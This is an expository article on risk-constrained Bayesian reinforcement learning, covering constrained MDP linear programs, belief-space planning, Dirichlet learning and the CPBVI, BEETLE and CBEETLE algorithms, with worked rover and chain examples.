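# Risk-constrained Bayesian reinforcement learning and finite-state controller synthesis

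## The basic model of learning within a cost limit

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial which actions earn it reward. These trials can do damage. For example, a Mars rover that should reach a target quickly can learn how its wheels slip on the local soil only by driving, perhaps next to a ditch from which nobody can recover it. Risk-constrained Bayesian reinforcement learning treats this as a planning problem. The designer specifies a probability distribution over the environments the rover might face (the prior), assigns a number to each kind of damage, and sets a limit on the expected total damage. Before the rover sets out, a computer searches for the policy, or way of acting, that collects the most reward within the limit, taking into account what the rover will learn on the way. The result is often a finite-state controller,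 which is a policy with a small fixed memory. Computing such a policy is called controller synthesis.

The damage can be minor. *Cost-Sensitive Exploration in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Kim and Poupart, 2012) mentions a robot that needs an expensive rescue after straying too far from its recharging station, but also a route planner that has to consider tolls while it learns travel times. The example of the rover and the ditches comes from *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2017). Both papers build on the same model.

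### Rewards, costs and a linear program

A Markov decision process describes an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. This chance depends only on the current state and action. The agent receives a reward R(s, a) at each step. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of choosing each action in each state.

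A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function C(s, a) and a bound c. The task is to maximise the expected total discounted reward from a start state s₀ while keeping the expected total discounted cost at or below c. The same scheme allows several costs, each with its own bound. Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward instead would require guessing the weight. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this as a reason to keep reward and cost separate, and lists finance, power grids and walking robots among the applications of CMDPs.

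If the transition probabilities are known, a linear program solves the CMDP. Its unknowns are the occupancies y(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

> maximise Σₛₐ R(s, a) y(s, a)
>
> subject to Σₐ′ y(s′, a′) = δ(s₀, s′) + γ Σₛₐ T(s′ | s, a) y(s, a) for every s′,
>
> Σₛₐ C(s, a) y(s, a) ≤ c, and y(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here δ(s₀, s′) is 1 if s′ is the start state and 0 otherwise. The equality requires the discounted visits to s′ to equal the initial visit, if there is one, plus the discounted arrivals through transitions. Any y that satisfies the equality corresponds to the policy π(a | s) = y(s, a) / Σₐ′ y(s, a′).

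The smallest example has a single state and two actions. The risky action earns 10 and costs 1, the safe action earns 2 and costs nothing, γ is 0.9 and the cost bound is 4. The discounted steps add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the balance condition reduces to y(risky) + y(safe) = 10. Moving one unit of occupancy from safe to risky adds 8 to the reward and 1 to the cost. The best solution therefore raises the cost to the bound, with y(risky) = 4, y(safe) = 6 and a value of 4 × 10 + 6 × 2 = 52. The policy chooses the risky action with probability 0.4 at every step. Always choosing the safe action would earn 20 at no cost, and always choosing the risky action would earn 100 at a cost of 10, which exceeds the bound.

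The coin lets the agent's expected cost equal the limit, which no fixed choice of action would achieve, and the agent can toss it in other ways. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, study when one can split a randomised policy, that is, write its occupancies as a weighted average of those of simpler policies. In the example, the agent can toss one coin before the start, then take the risky action forever with probability 0.4 and the safe one forever otherwise. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies in which the number of constraints limits the amount of randomisation along any trajectory. With one constraint, the agent can take the risky action four times, take it a fifth time with probability 0.855, and take the safe action from then on. All of these policies have expected cost 4 and value 52.

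Kim and colleagues point out two ways the CMDP differs from the ordinary problem. First, the best policy depends on where the agent starts, because the bound applies to the total cost from the start and all states share that one limit. Second, the program has no solution if every policy costs more than c.

### The price of a unit of cost

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint of the first. For the CMDP these unknowns are a value V(s) for each state and a multiplier λ for the cost bound:

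> minimise V(s₀) + cλ
>
> subject to V(s) ≥ R(s, a) − λ C(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the constraints describe an unconstrained problem in which the agent incurs a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The smallest V that satisfies the constraints is the optimal value of that problem. The term cλ adds back the penalty for the permitted amount of cost, c.

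In the one-state example the constraints become V ≥ 10 × (10 − λ), from the risky action, and V ≥ 20, from the safe one. At λ = 0 the sum V + 4λ is 100. It falls as λ rises to 8, where the two actions are equally attractive, V is 20 and the sum is 20 + 32 = 52. Above λ = 8 the agent no longer takes the risky action, V stays at 20 and the sum rises again. The solution is therefore λ = 8, and both programs have the optimal value 52. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, shows that the primal and dual values also agree for a wider class of problems under suitable conditions. λ is also the rate at which the optimal value rises as the bound c is loosened, so raising c from 4 to 5 increases the value by 8, to 60. Above c = 10 the bound excludes nothing and λ drops to 0.

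Solving the dual thus gives the weight that a designer would otherwise have to guess. The weight alone does not determine how to mix the two actions, though, because at λ = 8 every mixture is optimal for the penalized problem. The bound is needed to select 0.4.

How large the price can get depends on the slack τ, the amount by which one could lower the bound before no policy could meet it. Lee and colleagues give the case of a bound of 100 where the cheapest policy costs 30, which leaves τ = 70. In the one-state example the safe action costs nothing, so τ = 4. Lowering the bound by τ loses at least λτ of value, and if rewards lie between 0 and Rmax there is at most Rmax / (1 − γ) to lose. Hence

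> λ ≤ Rmax / (τ (1 − γ)).

In the example, the formula gives 10 / (4 × 0.1) = 25, while the true price is 8. With a cost bound of 0.1, it gives 1,000 and the true price is still 8, so the formula can greatly overestimate the price when the cost bound is close to the lowest achievable cost.

### Hidden states and beliefs

So far the agent has known its state at every step. Many agents do not, because their sensors are too limited to recover it, which is the situation that Spaan, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, introduces. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and a probability Z(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a has led to s′. The agent holds a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and revises it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

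> b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sign ∝ means that one rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the ground ahead is equally likely to be firm or loose, and a camera flags 80% of loose ground and 30% of firm ground. After a flag, the belief that the ground is loose is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73.

A belief contains all the information in the agent's history that is relevant to its next decision, so beliefs can serve as the states of a new, fully observable problem. The reward of action a at belief b is the average Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the cost is the corresponding average of C. A constrained POMDP with a bound on expected total cost becomes a CMDP over beliefs, and the linear program above applies with b in place of s. The best policy may again have to randomise. The program is hard to solve because the number of reachable beliefs is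 usually very large and can be infinite.

### Unknown probabilities as a hidden state

Planning can be extended to learning by treating the unknown transition probabilities as part of the hidden state. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) traces this idea to work on "dual control" in the 1960s. In *Optimal learning* (2002), Duff developed it into a decision process over what he called hyperstates and defined optimality over a distribution of environments that the agent is likely to meet.

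Let θ(s, a, s′) be the unknown probability that action a leads from s to s′, and let θ denote all of these probabilities together. Lee and colleagues define a hyper-state as the pair (s, θ). The agent observes s but not θ, which stays fixed, and after each action it observes only the state it has reached. Its belief over hyper-states is therefore a pair (s, b), where s is the known state and b is a posterior distribution over θ. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* instead uses "hyper-state" for the observed state together with the parameters of the posterior, which Lee and colleagues call a belief. Reward and cost depend on s and a as before.

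For b the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution for each pair of state and action. It is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with a positive parameter n(s, a, s′) for each possible outcome, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms θ(s, a, s′) raised to the power n(s, a, s′) − 1. When the agent observes a transition from s to s′ under a, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by θ(s, a, s′). That raises one exponent by 1. Learning therefore amounts to adding 1 to a counter, and the predicted probability of an outcome is its share of the counts:

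> P(s′ | s, b, a) = n(s, a, s′) / Σₛ″ n(s, a, s″).

Suppose the rover tries to cross a sandy slope and either gets across or slips. Starting counts of (1, 1) treat every slip probability as equally likely and predict a slip with probability 1/2. Ten attempts with two slips bring the counts to (9, 3) and the prediction to 1/4. A designer who starts from (90, 30) also predicts 1/4, but with much more confidence, so one more slip would raise the prediction only to 0.256, compared with 0.308 for counts of (9, 3). Kim and colleagues note that |S|² × |A| counters hold the entire belief, or 50 counters for five states and two actions.

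### Why exploration needs no separate rule

An agent in an unknown environment faces a choice between exploiting what it knows and exploring to know more. In the hyper-state formulation the balance follows from ordinary planning. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, show why by comparing two equations. The optimal value without a cost bound satisfies

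> V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, b′)],

where the reward may depend on the state reached and b′ is the posterior after the transition from s to s′. Pure exploitation uses the same equation with the old b on the right-hand side in place of b′. Such an agent still updates its counts as it goes along, but it chooses each action as though it would never learn anything more. With b′ in the equation, the plan covers what the agent would do after each possible outcome, so an action that teaches something useful gets credit for the better decisions that follow.

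For example, the rover has two journeys left, and discounting is negligible. A detour earns 5.5 for certain. The slope earns 10 if the rover gets across and nothing if it slips, and the counts are (1, 1). Under pure exploitation, the rover takes the detour twice, because 5.5 is more than the slope's expected 5, and earns 11. If it tries the slope first and gets across, the counts become (2, 1), a second attempt is worth 6.67, and it takes the slope again. If it slips, it takes the detour on the second journey. The expected total is 5 + ½ × 6.67 + ½ × 5.5, or about 11.08. Trying the slope first earns 0.5 less on average on the first journey, but the result raises the expected earnings of the second by more than that.

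Suppose each slip now has a cost of 1. The exploring plan has an expected cost of ½ for the first journey and ½ × ⅓ for the second, or 0.67 in total. Under a bound of 0.5, the rover can follow this plan with probability at most ¾. The best policy therefore chooses at random before the first journey, following the exploring plan with probability ¾ and otherwise taking the detour twice. Its value is 11.06. The cost bound limits exploration in the same way that it limited the risky action in the one-state example.

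Even the best learner without a cost bound averages 11.08, while a rover that knew the slip probability from the outset would average about 13.03 over the same prior. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that the best learning policy typically earns less early on than the best policy for known dynamics, because it first has to explore.

Asmuth and Littman (2012) state in *Learning is planning* that optimal behaviour in an unknown decision process is equivalent to optimal behaviour in a known one whose states are beliefs. The known process is hard to solve because it has so many states. Counts only go up, so an agent that keeps acting never returns to a belief it has left. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* puts the number of beliefs reachable at horizon t at |S|ᵗ when every state can follow every other, which is nearly ten million for five states and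 ten steps. Different orders of events can produce the same counts, which reduces the number slightly, but even one manoeuvre with two outcomes gives t + 1 possible pairs of counts after t attempts, and t has no upper limit. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) observes that an exact solution exists in principle over a finite horizon, from a particular state and set of counts. Over an infinite horizon, the linear program has infinitely many variables and constraints.

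### Finite-state controllers

One way to avoid a separate decision for every belief is to use a finite-state controller, which has finitely many memory nodes. Each node assigns a probability to each action. A rule gives the next node, or the probability of each next node, from the current node, the action and the latest observation. Duff already worked on improving learning policies of this form.

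The rover now faces an endless series of journeys from the same starting point, and two nodes make a usable controller. In the node Bold, the rover crosses the slope. It stays in Bold until it slips, then moves to Cautious, where it takes the detour on every later journey. Rewards and costs are as before, and γ is 0.9. For a slip probability of 0.25, the expected cost K from Bold satisfies K = 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75 × K, so K is 0.77. The value of Cautious is 5.5 / 0.1 = 55, and the value V of Bold satisfies V = 7.5 + 0.9 × (0.75 V + 0.25 × 55), so V is 61.2. Crossing the slope every time would have a value of 75 and an expected cost of 2.5.

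If the transition probabilities are known, the designer can find the value of any such controller by solving a system of linear equations, one for each combination of state and node. If they are unknown, the designer averages this value over the prior. This controller keeps no counts, but it learns in a crude way because its node depends on what has happened. It can never slip twice, so its total cost stays at or below 1 whatever the soil is like. However, it also gives up on a good slope after one slip. With a slip probability of 0.05, it earns 82.6, while continuing would earn 95. More nodes would allow a finer response, but *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* warns that many real problems would need far too many.

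### What the bound limits

"Risk" in this model means expected total cost, and the expectation averages over two things. One is chance, because the same policy in the same environment costs more on some runs than on others. In the one-state example, the policy that tosses a single coin at the start costs 10 on 40% of its runs and nothing on the rest. The policy that takes the risky action four or five times and then stops costs either 3.44 or 4.10. Both have an expected cost of exactly 4, which is the bound, and nothing in the linear program favours either policy.

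The expectation also averages over the prior. Suppose the designer thinks firm soil has probability 0.9 and loose soil 0.1, and a policy costs 1 on firm soil and 31 on loose soil. Its expected cost is 4, which meets the limit, although its cost on loose soil is almost eight times the limit. The real rover lands on only one kind of soil. If the prior understates the chance of loose soil, the computed expected cost of 4 is too low.

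Kim and colleagues chose expected cost mainly because the resulting optimisation is efficient. They name two stricter alternatives, a bound that holds on every run and a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. They also say that a designer can rule out an action in a given state entirely by leaving its cost undiscounted and setting the bound below the cost of taking it once. This seems too strong for a limit on expected cost, because a policy that takes an action costing 100 once with probability 0.04 still meets a bound of 4. If costs are never negative, excluding the action requires a bound of zero.

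Finally, the agent is uncertain only about transitions. Lee and colleagues, like most researchers in this area, assume that it starts with the reward and cost functions. The rover is given the cost of a ditch but has to learn how likely it is to slide into one. A hazard that the designer has assigned no cost adds nothing to the total, so a policy can run into it any number of times without getting any closer to the bound.

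## The first algorithms for hidden states and unknown dynamics, 2008–2012

The linear program over beliefs has too many variables to write down, so the first planners for constrained POMDPs used dynamic programming. Dynamic programming finds the best plans for one remaining step, uses them to build the best plans for two steps, and continues backwards. A plan consists of an action and a shorter plan for each observation that may follow. A plan's expected reward depends on the hidden state, so the planner stores one number per state in an α-vector. The plan's expected reward at belief b is the average b · α = Σₛ b(s) α(s), and an agent without a cost bound picks the stored plan with the highest average.

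### Two vectors for every plan

In *Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs*, Isom, Meyn and Braatz (2008) store a second vector with each plan, α_C, that holds the plan's expected cost from each state. At belief b, the agent takes the plan with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost b · α_C is within the bound c.

The difficulty is that the number of plans grows rapidly. With two actions and three observations, ten stored plans combine into 2 × 10³ = 2,000 longer ones, and those into 16 billion. The algorithm therefore prunes after each round, keeping only plans that are the best choice at some belief. Without a cost bound, a linear program can search for such a belief. With a bound, a rival plan matters only at beliefs where it meets the bound, and a linear program cannot express that condition. Isom and colleagues add a binary variable for each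 rival that switches off the comparison where the rival exceeds the bound. This makes each pruning test a mixed-integer linear program, which is generally much harder to solve.

Isom and colleagues also describe how to turn the surviving plans into a finite-state controller using Hansen's policy iteration, a 1998 method that alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it. Each surviving pair of vectors becomes a memory node.

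Isom and colleagues work through one example, a monitoring problem. A process changes at an unknown time, with probability 0.01 per step, and the agent sees one of three signals at each step. It should raise an alarm soon after the change, and the probability of raising it before the change must be at most 0.20. Four rounds of dynamic programming produced a policy that raises the alarm once the probability that the change has happened exceeds 0.40, with an expected delay of about 4 steps. They compare this policy with a known cautious rule with a threshold of 0.80.

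The threshold of 0.40 is hard to reconcile with the bound. An alarm raised when the probability of a change is p is false with probability 1 − p. The most informative signal multiplies the odds of a change by 4, so a probability below 0.40 can rise to at most about 0.73 in one step. If the process starts unchanged and the agent follows the rule until it raises an alarm, that alarm is false at least 27% of the time. The discrepancy may arise because four rounds cover only four steps of monitoring. Isom and colleagues call the method unsuitable for large problems and hope it will encourage work on approximate methods.

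### What pruning at every step discards

The algorithm applies the same bound c in every round. Plans from early rounds later become continuations of longer plans, so the algorithm has already discarded any continuation whose own cost exceeds c, even if the agent would rarely have reached it.

In an example from *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023), pruning at every step discards the best plan within the cost bound. A rover chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A is rocky with probability ½, and driving over rocks has a cost of 10. A sensor that is right 80% of the time reports on the ground. The bound on expected cost is 5, and there is no discounting. Tunnel A has an expected cost of 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of clear ground. Always taking tunnel A therefore has an expected cost of ½ × 8 + ½ × 2 = 5,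 and it earns a reward of 12, the most that any policy within the bound can earn. Pruning discards this plan because its expected cost after a report of rocks is 8, which exceeds the bound. The best remaining plan earns 10.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the bound is for. Kim, Lee and colleagues count it as one in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* (2011), because the problem limits only the expected total from the start. Ho and colleagues object to the plan that earns 12 because, half the time, it sends the rover into a tunnel that the rover has just learned is probably rocky, although a lower-cost route is open. They call this "stochastic self-destruction" and redefine the problem so that the cost incurred so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the bound after every history.

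Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, define a criterion even closer to the pruning rule of 2008. In their model the states are visible, and the expected cost of every continuation must stay below a threshold for the current state, regardless of the cost already incurred. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard if the policy may depend only on the current state. If it may also depend on the history, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a near-optimal policy that exceeds each threshold by at most a chosen margin.

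### A problem that needs a coin

Isom and colleagues looked only for deterministic policies. They relied on theorems stating that such policies suffice in constrained problems with a continuous state space, such as the space of beliefs. Kim and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the theorems also require that no single state have positive probability, either at the start or after a transition. A POMDP starts from one belief and moves to one of finitely many others, so it fails this condition.

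Their counterexample has three states and a single observation, which gives the agent no information about the state. In the starting state, action a₂ yields a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 and ends the process. The other action, a₁, is to wait. Each step of waiting has a 10% chance of moving the process to a state where a₂ still has a cost of 1 but yields no reward. The agent therefore has only one opportunity to earn a reward, and it is less likely to succeed the longer it waits.

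With γ = 0.9 and a cost bound of 0.95, a deterministic policy cannot choose a₂ immediately, because that costs 1. It has to wait one step, which lowers the discounted cost to 0.9 and gives an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A randomised policy can choose a₂ immediately with probability 0.95 and otherwise never choose it, which gives an expected reward of 0.95 at a cost of exactly 0.95. Randomising therefore increases the reward by 17% here, even though infinitely many beliefs are reachable.

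Kim and colleagues also gave an exact algorithm for randomised policies. It discards a plan only if, at every belief, some random mixture of the other plans would yield at least as much reward at no greater cost. This test searches over beliefs and mixtures together, and the products of the two make the optimisation problem quadratic. They describe the algorithm as of theoretical interest only.

### Point-based value iteration with a budget

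Their practical algorithm, which later authors call CPBVI, extends point-based value iteration. That method updates plans only at a finite sample of beliefs that the agent might reach. One α-vector per sampled belief is enough in an unconstrained problem but not under a cost bound, because the best plan then also depends on how much more cost the agent may incur, which the belief does not include.

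CPBVI therefore samples pairs (b, d), where d is the admissible cost, the expected cost that the agent may still incur from now on. Kim and colleagues take the idea from Piunovskiy and Mao (2000), in *Constrained Markovian decision processes*, who had used dynamic programming to construct optimal strategies under constraints. The admissible cost starts at the bound c, and each action changes it:

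> d₀ = c, dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

Dividing by γ converts the remaining admissible cost into the units of the next step, when costs count for less. With c = 4 and γ = 0.9, an action that costs 1 leaves 3 / 0.9 = 3.33, and an action that costs nothing raises the admissible cost to 4 / 0.9 = 4.44. The formula deducts the expected cost at the current belief. If a rover's belief gives a rock low probability, the deduction is the same whether the rover hits the rock or misses it, because policies in this model do not react to the costs that actually occur.

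At each pair (b, d) the algorithm has to choose among the stored plans. It solves a small linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities wᵢ of following plan i:

> maximise Σᵢ wᵢ (b · αᵢ,R)
>
> subject to Σᵢ wᵢ (b · αᵢ,C) ≤ d, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1, and wᵢ ≥ 0.

Suppose one stored plan has reward 10 and cost 6 at this belief, another has reward 4 and cost 1, and the cost bound d is 3. The solution is to follow the first plan with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6, which gives a cost of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 and a reward of 6.4. With one cost bound, at most two plans need a positive probability.

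An update at (b, d) goes through these steps:

1. For each action a, subtract its expected cost from d and divide by γ.
2. Share the result among the possible observations in proportion to their probabilities.
3. For each observation, solve the linear program above to find the best mixture of stored plans within that share.
4. Add the immediate reward and cost of a to the discounted mixtures, which gives one new pair of vectors for each action.
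5. Solve the linear program once more, over the actions, and store the one or two pairs that receive a positive probability.

The number of stored pairs is thus at most twice the number of sampled points, however many rounds the algorithm runs.

During execution, the agent solves the same linear program for its current belief and admissible cost, draws one of the plans, and resets the admissible cost to that plan's expected cost. In the example, the admissible cost of 3 becomes 6 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, which still averages 3. The agent then takes the plan's action, applies the recursion to the new admissible cost, updates its belief after the observation, and solves the program again.

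Step 2 is a shortcut that shares the allowed cost among observations in proportion to their probability, so the same expected cost is allowed after each one. In the tunnel example, this limit is 5 after either report, but the plan that earns 12 needs 8 after a report of rocks and 2 after a report of clear ground, so CPBVI cannot find it. Kim and colleagues knew the rule was not ideal, but they accepted it because comparing every combination of continuations would have made the number of plans explode again, and they found the resulting vectors good enough.

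### How well CPBVI worked

In the 2011 experiments, the algorithm for randomised policies obtained the predicted reward of 0.95 on the counterexample. Kim and colleagues then tested the methods on a discounted version of the monitoring problem, with γ = 0.95 and the false-alarm bound of 0.20. The 2008 mixed-integer method could not get beyond six rounds of dynamic programming, and the exact quadratic method could not get beyond five. CPBVI, with 500 sampled pairs, passed ten rounds without difficulty. Its running time grew linearly with the number of rounds, and its policy performed close to the exact one.

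The largest test was a telephone dialogue in which an agent sells tickets between three cities and mishears the caller 20% of the time. Each turn has a reward of −1, and a ticket with the wrong origin or destination has a cost of 1. The problem has 1,945 states, 16 actions and 18 observations, and 50 sampled pairs were enough for a usable policy. As Kim and colleagues lowered the cost bound from 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.05, the agent took more turns to check what the caller wanted.

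Kim and colleagues add that CPBVI can violate the cost constraint because it estimates future cost from only the sampled beliefs. They propose using an upper bound on cost instead where a violation would be serious, but did not do so because the violations they saw were small enough to leave "fairly good results".

Ho and colleagues, who were comparing CPBVI with their own algorithm, got worse results when they ran it for 300 seconds on each of six problems. On a larger version of the tunnel problem, with a bound of 1, its policy earned an average reward of 1.92 at a cost of 1.62. A planner with a practically unlimited budget earns the same reward at a cost of 1.6, so the bound had no visible effect on CPBVI. On two versions of a problem in which a rover collects rock samples, CPBVI's policy had zero reward and zero cost. CGCP, another planner for the same kind of bound, earned 11.98 and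 10.78 at costs of 1.00 and 0.945, against a bound of 1. On the small tunnel example, CPBVI earned 8.39. The shortcut in step 2 rules out 12 but does not explain a result below 10. Ho and colleagues attribute the poor results on large problems to too little search. Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues had already reported in 2015, in *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, that their method outperformed CPBVI.

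### Polynomials in place of vectors

CPBVI assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. If they are part of the hidden state, a plan's value depends on the continuous parameters θ, so a list with one number per state cannot represent it. The value must instead be represented by a function α_s(θ) for each observed state s, and the algorithm must have a way to store these functions.

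Poupart and colleagues had found one in 2006, for learning without a cost bound. They proved that these functions are always polynomials in the unknown probabilities. With no steps left, every plan is worth 0, which is a trivial polynomial. Placing an action a in front of existing plans gives

> α_s(θ) = Σₛ′ θ(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ α_s′(θ)],

and this only multiplies polynomials by an unknown probability, adds constants and sums the results.

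The rover with two journeys left gives a small case. Let p be the unknown probability of getting across the sandy slope. The exploring plan, which returns to the slope after a success and takes the detour after a slip, is worth 10p + p × 10p + (1 − p) × 5.5, or

> 5.5 + 4.5p + 10p².

Under the uniform prior, the averages of p and p² are ½ and ⅓, which gives the earlier value of 11.08. For a different belief, only these averages change.

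Their algorithm, BEETLE (Bayesian Exploration Exploitation Tradeoff in LEarning), simulates a default or random policy to collect pairs of state and belief, and performs its updates at those pairs. Each update can multiply the number of terms in a polynomial by the number of states, so the polynomials soon become too long to store. BEETLE therefore replaces each new polynomial with the closest combination of a fixed set of terms, the basis, which Poupart and colleagues take from the sampled beliefs. Each transition adds one power to both the value function and the Dirichlet density, so terms from the beliefs should fit the value function. Because the basis is fixed, BEETLE can compute in advance how each update changes the coefficients, and the updates become matrix multiplications.

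All of this takes place before the agent starts. The agent then only has to update its counts and look up an action, which took less than 0.3 seconds in the tests.

### The chain and its priors

BEETLE's simplest test was the chain, a standard problem with five states in a row. One action moves the agent forward one state, and in the last state it earns a reward of 10. The other returns the agent to the first state and earns a reward of 2. With probability 0.2, the agent slips and the action it did not choose takes effect.

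Poupart and colleagues varied how much the agent knows at the start. In the "tied" version, the only unknown is the slip probability, which is the same for both actions. In the "semi" version, each of the two actions has its own unknown slip probability. In the "full" version, all transitions are unknown, which gives 40 free parameters. All the priors were uniform.

Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, an agent that knew the true probabilities would collect a total reward of 3,677. BEETLE collected 3,650 in the tied version and 3,648 in the semi version, but only 1,754 in the full one. A purely exploitative agent collected 3,642, 3,257 and 3,078 respectively. Planning for exploration therefore improved the result with two unknowns but did much worse than pure exploitation with 40. Poupart and colleagues explain that a policy computed in advance for an unrestricted prior has to suit too many possible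 environments. With a prior that favoured the true probabilities strongly enough, BEETLE collected 3,656 in the full version.

They add that the tied version needs no exploration. Both actions slip with the same probability, so the agent learns equally from either.

### CBEETLE

In 2012 Kim and colleagues combined the two lines of work in an algorithm called CBEETLE, which stores each plan as a pair of polynomials, one for reward and one for cost. For example, the cost of the rover's exploring plan becomes (1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p². Each sampled point now consists of an observed state, the Dirichlet counts and an admissible cost.

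CBEETLE also replaces the proportional sharing of the budget. For each action a, one linear program chooses the mixture of plans for every successor state s′ together with the share d(s′) of the budget that each successor receives:

> maximise Σᵢ,ₛ′ w(i, s′) rᵢ(s′)
>
> subject to Σᵢ w(i, s′) kᵢ(s′) ≤ d(s′) and Σᵢ w(i, s′) = 1 for every s′,
>
> Σₛ′ d(s′) = (d − C(s, a)) / γ, and w(i, s′) ≥ 0.

Here rᵢ(s′) and kᵢ(s′) are the expected reward and cost of plan i after a transition to s′, already multiplied by the probability of that transition. The same program works for ordinary constrained POMDPs, with observations in place of successor states. In the tunnel example, the shares must add up to 5. Proportional sharing fixes them at 2.5 each. The new program can assign 4 to a report of rocks and 1 to a report of clear ground, which are the expected costs of 8 and 2 multiplied by ½, so it can find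 the plan that earns 12.

The unknown probabilities do not enlarge this program, because CBEETLE averages each polynomial over the current belief and enters only the resulting numbers. To save time, CBEETLE skips a sampled point in the current round if its value has already improved because of a plan computed for another point.

### The 2012 tests

Kim and colleagues gave the chain a cost of 1 for each use of the forward action. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always moves forward incurs a total discounted cost of 100, so a bound of 100 rules out no policy. They tested the tied and semi versions with uninformative priors and omitted the full version because BEETLE had failed on it. CBEETLE ran for 60 rounds on 500 sampled beliefs, 50 of which supplied the basis. The results are discounted averages over 200 trials of 1,000 steps. The second column shows what Kim and colleagues call the utopic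 value, apparently the most an agent could earn if it knew the slip probability.

| Bound | Utopic value | Reward, tied | Cost, tied | Minutes, tied | Reward, semi | Cost, semi | Minutes, semi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 354.77 | 354.68 | 100.00 | 2.4 | 354.68 | 100.00 | 3.7 |
| 75 | 325.75 | 287.70 | 75.05 | 2.4 | 287.64 | 75.05 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 296.73 | 264.97 | 49.96 | 44.3 | 256.76 | 50.09 | 70.7 |
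| 25 | 238.95 | 212.19 | 25.12 | 80.6 | 204.84 | 25.01 | 139.3 |

The average costs are very close to the bounds. Where they exceed a bound, the excess is within the 95% confidence interval, which is at most 0.16 on either side.

The rewards are less convincing, falling 11 to 12% below the utopic value with the tied prior whenever the bound has an effect. The policy for a bound of 75 is clearly not the best available, because an agent could do better by tossing a fair coin before the start to choose between the policies for bounds of 100 and 50. In the tied version, this would give an average cost of 74.98 and an average reward of about 310, compared with CBEETLE's reward of 287.70 at a cost of 75.05. In the semi version, the average reward would be about 306, compared with 287.64.

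The maze is a larger problem. An agent moves through a grid of 33 reachable cells and collects up to three flags. When it reaches the goal, it receives a reward equal to the number of flags it has collected and returns to the start. Each move has a 10% chance of ending in a neighbouring cell at right angles to the intended direction. The 33 cells and eight possible combinations of collected flags give 264 states. The agent has a battery, so every action costs 1, except that staying at the recharging station at the start costs nothing. While the agent waits there, the admissible cost grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which Kim and colleagues interpret as recharging.

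Kim and colleagues ran only the tied prior here because of computing time, with 2,000 sampled beliefs and 100 trials of 2,000 steps. The discount factor of 0.95 limits the total cost to 20. With the bound at 20, CBEETLE earned 1.02, the same as BEETLE. With the bound at 18, it earned 0.93 at an average cost of 17.96, and the utopic value was 0.97. Under the tighter bound, the agent waited at the station between the first flag and the second. It also returned there often before the first flag, which they attributed to active exploration while it was still uncertain about its movements.

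In both problems the cost depends only on the state and the agent's action, so the agent, which knows both, knows the exact cost of an action before taking it. This probably helps explain why the averages in the chain are so close to the bounds. Neither problem has a hazard like the rover's slope, where the unknown probability determines whether damage occurs. The tests therefore show how CBEETLE limits a known cost while it learns, but provide little evidence of how it would handle an unknown hazard.

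### Slow programs and inexact costs

Tighter bounds made the computation much slower. Lowering the bound from 100 to 25 in the tied chain increased the running time from 2.4 to 80.6 minutes, and lowering it from 20 to 18 in the maze increased the time from about 4 hours to about 12. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the linear program solved at each sampled point. The algorithm stores one pair of functions for each plan in the solution, which is a single plan when the budget is ample but usually a mix of two when the budget is binding. A tighter bound is binding at more points, which leaves more pairs to process in the next round. In the tied chain, the slowdown was abrupt. A bound of 75 reduced the reward by 67 without measurably increasing the running time, which then jumped between 75 and 50.

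Kim and colleagues also concede that CBEETLE can break the cost bound, because it projects the cost polynomials onto the basis too. For example, the rover's exploring plan has an expected cost of 1 − p². If the basis contains only a constant and p, the closest fit to this function over all values of p is 1.17 − p. Both average 0.67 under the uniform prior, so the projection does no harm at the start. After many attempts, half of them successful, the agent is nearly sure that p is close to ½. The plan's expected cost is now about 0.75, but the projected function still gives 0.67. If the admissible cost is 0.7, the algorithm would accept the plan even though it exceeds the bound.

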